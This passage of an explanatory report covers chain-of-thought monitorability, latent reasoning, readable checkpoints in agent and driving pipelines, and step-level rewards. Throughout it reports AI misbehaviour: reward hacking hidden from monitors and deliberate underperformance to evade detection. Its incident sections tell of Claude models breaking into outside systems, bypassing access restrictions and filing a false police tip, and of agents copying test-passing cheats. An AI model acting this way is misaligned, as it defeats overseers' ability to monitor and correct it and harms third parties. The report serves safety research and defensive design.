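Emmons and colleagues consider most of the differences negligible, but these percentages are compatible with a fair number of incomplete texts. Qwen3's average coverage score is 0.19 points below the maximum of 4. Since an incomplete text loses at least one point, up to 19 percent of Qwen3's correct answers could have been missing a necessary step. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure is at most 2.5 percent.

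A justification the model wrote after settling on its answer could still get full marks. The method also doesn't test models that try to evade a monitor, and the researchers recommend separate tests for evasion.

### When training rewards the wrong thing

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) studied what happens when a training reward differs from what the prompt asks for. Developers can't always avoid this mismatch, because they can't check every complex task perfectly. Yan and Hewitt used reinforcement learning to train three open models on three tasks. For each task, they trained one copy with a correct reward and another with a faulty one. Neither reward depended on the chain of thought.

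The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each chain of thought and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. Its score is the share of chains it flagged from the wrongly rewarded models, multiplied by the share it cleared from the correctly rewarded ones. A perfect monitor scores 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The table shows averages across the three models. A "hack" is an output that follows the faulty reward instead of the task. The last column shows the effect of a remedy that Yan and Hewitt propose.

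| What the prompt asks for | What the faulty reward favours | Hacks | Monitor's score | Score with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| A fair comparison of two equally good answers | The answer from a Gemini model | 98% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Code that passes all the tests | Code that passes only some of the tests | 62% | 0.17 | 0.82 |

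Over all three tasks, the monitor scored 0.17, worse than a coin toss. It rarely raised false alarms but flagged only 18 percent of the hacks. In the first task, the models' chains of thought mostly discussed how to stay within the word limit, even though their answers could be three times too long. In some of the coding runs, the chain of thought shrank to short phrases such as "Output code". Replacing a weaker monitor with GPT-5.6 Luna had raised the score by only 0.12 on average, because even a stronger monitor can't find evidence that is missing from the text.

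This can happen even when the prompt doesn't contradict the reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the monitor's score fell further for two of the three models. It rose for the third, which tended to list the many topics its answer would cover.

Their remedy makes the chain of thought mention the reward. The researchers save outputs and their rewards from a first training run. Another language model proposes eight descriptions of what the reward seems to favour, and the researchers keep the one that most increases an untrained model's reward when they add it to the prompt. They then return to the original model and add the description to half of the prompts while it generates practice answers. Finally, they train it to produce the successful answers, including their chains of thought, from prompts without the description.

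The monitor then caught 85 percent of the cases instead of 18 percent. The models still hacked in 79 percent of their outputs, down from 87 percent, but they now wrote sentences such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The remedy also caused false alarms about correctly trained models, especially in the comparison task. Because the researchers deliberately made the rewards faulty, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in commercial training.

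Other kinds of training can also make chains of thought less useful to a monitor. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025) that reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective at catching reward hacking than watching only its actions. But if training penalises the model whenever the monitor detects misbehaviour, the model may learn to leave the evidence out of its chain of thought and keep misbehaving. Yan and Hewitt cite research on two less deliberate ways that training can affect the reasoning. A grader that should score only the final answer may accidentally see the chain of thought too, so training rewards reasoning that the grader scores highly. And because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, training that changes the answers can also change the reasoning.

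### Newer models write less

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. It used tests from a suite it had introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In one kind of test, a monitor has to work out whether a hint changed the model's answer.

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. Among longer chains, the gap between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly closed. The exception was some health questions where the researchers' hint had influenced Astra's answer, but its chain of thought contained a reason that seemed independent of the hint. A monitor given only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but one given both actions and reasoning generally did worse with Astra.

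Astra can also do more reasoning without writing it down, so more of its work is hidden from readers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it on competition mathematics with no chain of thought. Its time horizon, the length of problem a model solves half the time, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

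Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at following instructions about how to write its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can change how it writes its reasoning on request might also be able to write it in a way that misleads a monitor. OpenAI is still looking for the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not directly grade the chain of thought to any significant extent, and quite confident that changes in Astra's architecture are not responsible.

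A model can evade a monitor by not writing down the incriminating step, by giving an innocent account of it, or by writing less when told that a monitor is reading. OpenAI tested this by instructing models to do badly on a multiple-choice exam and avoid detection. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of the answers that GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong on purpose, but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's.

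When OpenAI told Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems that required written reasoning, a monitor with access to everything always noticed. This supports Korbak's argument about working memory, although Astra's results without a chain of thought suggest that fewer tasks now require one. OpenAI released Astra partly because it was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety and security restrictions, and partly because most signs of evasion came from tests that told it to evade.

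Other developers report similar trends. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning is still legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

### Reasoning inside the network

A model can also reason without text by feeding its internal numbers back into itself, which researchers call latent reasoning. Each agent in LatentMAS does this before passing its memory on. One version is the looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Raschka's *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, so it has the depth of a 44-layer model but stores only 22. The four-layer adding model could add all 12 numbers without writing a subtotal by looping through its layers three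 times.

Yu and colleagues argue that written reasoning is inefficient because many words serve only to make the text grammatical, and each token requires another pass through the whole model. According to Kahn, studies have found that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power, but he doesn't name the studies. The saving must depend on the comparison, because running 22 layers twice takes about as much arithmetic as running 44 different layers once. Looping by itself therefore saves memory, and it saves computing power only if the looped model matches a larger model or writes fewer tokens.

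Looping doesn't necessarily remove the chain of thought, and Raschka compares its effect to roughly doubling the size of a model. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes looped models that may go further, because the early passes for a new token can read what later passes stored for previous tokens. Information could then return to earlier layers without going through the text. The model would still have to write tokens for long calculations, but these could be meaningless filler. Limiting the number of loops per token would not necessarily limit total hidden reasoning.

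Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing it down. It builds on earlier work at Google DeepMind. By this kind of measure, the four-layer adding model would score 4, or 12 if it looped three times.

A few days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used looped layers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues responded that the company had limited its use of looped layers to keep the reasoning readable, Kahn reports. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to architecture. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because competitors might loop more of the network until nobody could read the reasoning. TNW (2026) notes that people on both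 sides of the dispute, including Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 position paper that called chain-of-thought monitorability fragile.

Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design, and that no developer of a leading model has confirmed using an architecture that reasons mainly in latent space. They also cite the researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who want commitments, or possibly regulation, to preserve architectures whose reasoning people can follow.

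### What readable reasoning costs

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained a language model to write mathematics solutions that a weaker model could check, a method known as prover-verifier training. The solutions became easier to check, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers.

The evidence on what readable reasoning costs for today's leading models is indirect. If Kahn's figures are right, a developer who avoids looping pays two to ten times as much for computing. That overstates the cost of keeping reasoning readable, because a looped model can still write a chain of thought, as Astra reportedly does.

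Developers could also make models easier to monitor by having them write more. OpenAI finds that this generally helps monitors, but every additional token takes time and computing power. Yan and Hewitt's remedy requires a second training run. Running the monitor takes computing power too. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring all of Astra's work with tools, but gives no figure.

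Keeping reasoning readable will probably cost developers more as models get better at solving problems without writing out the steps. If a model needs a chain of thought to solve a problem, the developer gets readable text as a by-product. Once the model can solve the same problem without one, the developer has to pay to generate text that no longer improves the answer, and the model may not rely on that text.

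### Five conditions and what developers publish

Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly publish evidence on five conditions for effective monitoring. Their version, which covers disclosures up to mid-October, updates a proposal that Davies and Oliver Guest first circulated in July 2026.

| Condition | One way it can fail | What developers should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a chain of thought and needs it for complex reasoning | Reasoning moves into latent space | The raw text and relevant details of the architecture, to qualified outsiders |
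| People can read it | The text drifts into a compressed private style | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the actual calculation | The model writes a justification after settling on the answer | Results of several faithfulness tests |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak | The share of harmful actions that escape it |
| Reading the text adds something to watching the actions | The text is too poor to help | The monitor's results with the text, the actions and both |

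If the first condition fails, there is no reasoning to read, so the other conditions no longer matter. The proposal calls for details of the architecture as well as the text because a looped model may still write a chain of thought while doing much of its reasoning outside that text.

Davies and Bearman compared the proposal with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish. All three fully disclose the fifth item and partly disclose the other four. Davies and Bearman conclude that all five items are feasible to disclose because at least one developer has reported each. For four of them, however, the developers reported only part of the information, such as results from a single test or a summary instead of the raw data. The companies also define and measure the same properties differently, so outsiders can't easily compare their models. Google DeepMind's legibility scores come closest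 to the proposal, which uses the same scale as Emmons and colleagues.

Outsiders need the raw text to check a developer's results, and they don't always get it. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought and had to compare Astra with an older model. When UK AISI ran long simulated cybersecurity tasks through the customer interface, it found that up to 80 percent of the reasoning summaries were missing. But competitors can train their own models on the raw text, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out, so the proposal limits access to groups such as governments and accredited researchers.

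The researchers hope that publishing the results will make developers more reluctant to let monitorability decline, and will assure each company that its competitors are making the same sacrifices. This approach has limits, since OpenAI published Astra's decline in monitorability, drew criticism and released the model anyway. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research separately propose that each company also publish how it weighs better performance against monitorability. OpenAI has promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are safe, but the system card doesn't specify the limit.

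## Which steps of an agent pipeline should stay readable?

While fixing the double charges, the shop's agents may produce a plan, several drafts, dozens of messages, new code, test results and a long list of commands. The owner has no time to read it all. The imaging experiments suggest how she could choose which steps to keep as checkpoints, but they didn't involve agents, so applying their results to agents is only an argument by analogy.

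### Four questions about each step

An engineer who has to decide whether a step should stay readable can ask:

- Does an action follow that nobody can undo?
- Can someone test the step against evidence from outside the model?
- Do people need the step for anything besides the current task?
- Can a reader who wasn't trained with the pipeline use it?

With learned acquisition, the scanner skips some k-space columns that nobody can collect after the patient leaves, so someone needs to look at the image before then. Similarly, someone needs to check an agent's work before it pays out money, sends an email or deletes a database. If people can easily undo a mistake, checking afterwards is usually enough.

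A check is independent of the model if it uses outside evidence. The data-consistency test compares an image with the scanner's measurements, and developers can similarly test an agent's code by running it. No comparable check exists for the reasons a planner gives for its plan.

Records are also useful for questions nobody had in mind when they stored them. A prostate scan can show a rectal tumour, and old agent transcripts can show past incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up connected them to the internet. The company had found the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this scan missed some transcripts, and that in August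 staff discovered a fourth case, from January. They then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. They found no other case as serious. Web addresses appear in tool calls, so this search might have worked even if the agents had exchanged latent messages, but staff could not have worked out afterwards what the agents had told each other.

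The question about outside readers comes from the liver experiment, in which joint training with equal weights produced images that an outside network could hardly use. An engineer can run a similar test on a written plan by giving it to another developer's model and asking for the code. If that model does well with plans written by people but badly with the agents' plans, the agents probably rely on something that an outsider can't get from the text.

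Engineers have reason to want a checkpoint when a step leads to an irreversible action or its output will be used beyond the task. The checkpoint's usefulness depends on whether people outside the pipeline can read it and test it against independent evidence. If an important step can't be read or tested, storing it won't help much, and the engineer should change its form. For example, the planner could write its limits as a list of permitted commands, which ordinary software can enforce.

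The analogy between medical imaging and agents is weakest where a model can react to being checked. A language model may write less when told that a monitor is reading, whereas an MRI scanner takes the same measurements whether or not a radiologist will look at the image. For agents, evidence from outside the model should therefore count for more than convincing text the model wrote.

### Driving networks that keep readable outputs

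Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because they start from sensor data, as medical imaging systems do, and take irreversible actions, as agents do. Many earlier systems used separate models to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) joined these steps in one network, UniAD. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls UniAD a conceptual turning point.

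UniAD turns camera images into a bird's-eye map of internal features. One module tracks other road users, and another finds lanes and crossings. A third predicts where each road user will go, and a fourth predicts which patches of ground will be occupied. A final module then plans the car's path. The modules mostly pass each other latent representations, one list of numbers for each road user or piece of road. But each module also converts its numbers into something a person can read, such as a box around a car or a predicted path.

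Training compares these readable outputs with labels and adds their errors to the error in the planned path. This is joint training, in the terms used for scanners. The table shows the results when Hu and colleagues left tasks out. Path error is the distance between the planned path and the path a human driver took in the recording.

| Tasks in training | Average path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
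| Planning only | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| All five, as separate outputs | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| All except occupied ground | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| All five, connected to the planner | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

The planner improved when the other tasks were connected to it. Readable outputs alone didn't help, since the planner did worse when each task had its own separate output than it did with no other tasks. Most of the drop in collisions came with the prediction of occupied ground.

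UniAD uses that prediction in readable form. After the network has proposed a path, ordinary optimisation software looks for the path that minimises

λ₁ × (squared distance from the proposed path) + λ₂ × (closeness to occupied ground).

If the proposed path clips a parked van, the second term is large, so the software shifts the path sideways until a further shift would add more to the first term than it takes off the second. In a separate test of the planner, this correction lowered the collision rate three seconds ahead from 1.39 to 1.05 percent. The path error one second ahead rose from 0.44 to 0.54 metres, which Hu and colleagues accept because they care more about avoiding collisions than about imitating the human driver.

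Joint training had little effect on the accuracy of the readable outputs. UniAD's tracking score was 0.355 when the network learned only tracking and mapping, and 0.358 when it learned all five tasks. *DualAD* (2024), which builds on UniAD and a similar system, reports a slight decline in perception after end-to-end training.

However, the readable outputs don't contain everything the planner uses. Hu and colleagues describe cases in which the tracker missed an object but the planned path was still reasonable. The planner also uses the internal feature map, so it can respond to objects the tracker misses. This helps passengers but makes crashes harder to investigate, because a missing box in the tracker's output doesn't prove that the planner had no information about the object.

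### Does driving need those outputs?

The evidence that readable outputs improve driving is weaker than it appears from UniAD's table. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) describes UAD, which does not use UniAD's modules or hand-made 3D labels. UAD's collision rate three seconds ahead was 0.43 percent, compared with 0.71 percent for UniAD, and it ran 3.4 times as fast.

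Both results come from recorded drives, in which the car never follows the planned path. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) showed that on such tests, a small network given only the car's own state, such as its speed, matched the best systems on path error and collisions. A car travelling straight at a steady speed will usually still be doing so a second later, and a planner can predict that without detecting anything. UAD also did well in a simulator, where the car does follow the plan. It beat VAD, another system that predicts road users and lanes, by 41 points on a driving score.

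Later systems kept the readable tasks but arranged them differently. *PARA-Drive* (2024) runs the modules in parallel instead of in sequence and reports nearly three times the speed with no loss of interpretability. In *UniTeD* (2026), learning perception and planning together worked better than learning them separately. Generating the perception outputs by diffusion, which starts from noise and removes it step by step, added another 0.7 points to the driving score. This suggests better perception still helps planning, but it doesn't show that the perception outputs have to be readable.

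Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, keeps readable outputs mainly for checking. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a model whose parts exchange latent representations and learn from errors passed back through the whole system. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, which Waymo uses to check the car's decisions on the road, run simulations and give feedback during training. EMMA, a Waymo research model that works directly from camera data, has similar outputs, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

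Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a separate onboard system checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The proposed path is a good checkpoint by all four questions. Nobody can undo a crash, the laws of physics don't depend on the network, engineers can replay the path in a simulator, and any program can read a list of positions. Both posts are the company's own descriptions, and neither compares driving with and without the readable outputs. Such a check can also pass a path that obeys every rule but hits a cyclist whom no part of the system detected.

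### A code change that reaches the live shop

Suppose the shop's agents find that the payment code runs twice when a customer reloads the page. Fixing the problem takes 60 tool calls. Of these, 57 only read data or change a private copy of the code. The other three release the corrected code, refund the affected customers and email them. The times in the table are assumptions for this example.

| Step | Should it stay readable? | Main reason | Time for the check |
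|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion and drafts | It may become latent | No action follows directly, and little outside evidence could confirm it | None |
| Final plan | Yes | The owner can compare it with her request | 2 minutes |
| New code | Yes | A computer can run it, and other developers will have to maintain it | 10 minutes |
| Test results | Yes | They come from running the code, not from a model's opinion of it | 5 minutes |
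| 57 harmless tool calls | Yes, in a log | They help to explain a failure later | None at the time |
| 3 tool calls with outside effects | Yes, and software holds them for approval | Nobody can fully undo them | 3 minutes |
| Approval | Yes | It shows who approved which version | A few seconds |

The checks add about 20 minutes. Approving every tool call, at a minute each, would take the owner an hour, and she would probably stop reading carefully long before the end. She could instead read a random sample of the harmless calls later, as in the scan audits.

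At the speed LatentMAS reached in its programming test, a discussion that takes nine minutes as text would take about three in latent form. That saves six minutes, which is less time than a developer needs to read the code. The saving matters more to a company that runs thousands of such jobs with nobody waiting for each one.

The discussion can become latent here because its results still go through readable code, tests and held commands before they reach the customers. However, nobody could then monitor the discussion for signs that an agent intended to cheat. In other jobs, the text may be nearly all there is to check. If the owner asks the agents which supplier to trust, she can't test the answer by running it as a program, so she should keep the discussion readable.

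Tests written by the worker agent are weak independent evidence that its code works, because the agent can write tests that its code will pass. The pipeline should use tests that the worker can't see or change. Each approval should also apply to only one exact version of the code, or the worker could change a line afterwards and the approval would still cover it.

Sometimes the simplest safeguard is to make an action easier to undo. Suppose the shop takes 10,000 orders a day and the new code spoils one order in 50. A full release would spoil about 200 orders a day. If the shop first sends only 1 percent of orders through the new code, it would spoil about two a day. The owner could also schedule the refunds for the next morning to leave time to cancel them.

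### Should training reward the steps or only the result?

A readable step can be wrong even when the result is right. Suppose a model has to calculate 12 × 3 − 6 and writes "12 × 3 = 38, and 38 − 6 = 30". The answer is correct because the two errors cancel. This solution gets full marks in training that rewards only results, but not in training that rewards correct steps.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding only the results with giving feedback on the steps, using school mathematics problems. Rewarding only the results produced about as many correct answers and needed less labelling. Getting correct reasoning as well required feedback on the steps, or a learned reward that imitated it. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.4 percent of those from their best method had faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0 percent for the best earlier system.

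In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that feedback on steps could also improve the answers. One model wrote many solutions to each competition problem, and a second model picked one. The second model picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of problems when trained on judgements of individual steps, and for 72.4 percent when trained only on final answers. People had to supply about 800,000 of the step judgements. The experiment trained only the model that picked solutions, so it doesn't show what happens if the model that writes them is trained to score well on its steps.

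Later work made developers more cautious about rewarding individual steps. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that step-based rewards had not worked well for its R1 model, because it was hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and a learned judge invited reward hacking. The experiment by Baker and colleagues gave another reason for caution, since penalties for suspicious reasoning taught a model to hide its intentions. Rewarding only results does not fully prevent such concealment either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which models learned it although training penalised only their final actions. The concealment also carried over to new tasks.

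These results are consistent if the important difference between steps is what a judge can check them against. UniAD's training compares a predicted box with the labelled position of a car, and a mathematician can check a line of arithmetic by working through it. A monitor judging a model's motives usually has little besides the model's own text, so the model can earn the reward by changing only the text. On this reading, the shop's developer could reward the agents for code that passes hidden tests, but should leave their private reasoning out of the reward.

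### A false tip that nobody stopped

A readable step protects people only if someone reads it in time. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only in October, when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to police.

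Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with others in which Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. In other cases, Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its page-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

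The tip was in plain English, and anyone who had compared it with the web page could have seen the problem: it reported a sighting of someone "matching the description", but the page contained no description. However, there was no hold before submission. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

A list of forbidden actions fails when its author forgets one. The shop would be safer if software held every command that sends something outside unless the owner had listed it as harmless. This would cause more interruptions, because even a web search submits a form, and the owner would have to add harmless commands to her list as they came up. Anthropic chose a blunter remedy and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

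### Rejected cheats that other agents copied

Catching a bad step in time may not be enough if other agents can still read it. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Suppose a test expects 2 + 2 to give 5. An honest agent can submit correct code that fails the test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent can break the instructions by writing code that returns 5 for exactly that input.

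Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. In a later experiment with the same model, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats and the reviewer's decisions in a shared record, and 59 of these 172 agents (34 percent) cheated. They could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test.

Agents were much more likely to copy a cheat if the record labelled it as accepted. In one experiment, 96 percent copied a cheat with this label. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered this to 68 percent. Warnings from an honest agent worked better if they came before the cheat was labelled as accepted. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did if it already had the label.

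Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates may be quite different in ordinary work. The rates also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

This gives the shop a reason to decide separately what people can read and what other agents can read. The owner needs the rejected code to find out what went wrong, but the next worker agent probably doesn't. Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop the copying. Switching the team to latent messages would be a poor substitute, because those internal states might pass on the same trick and the owner could no longer trace its source.
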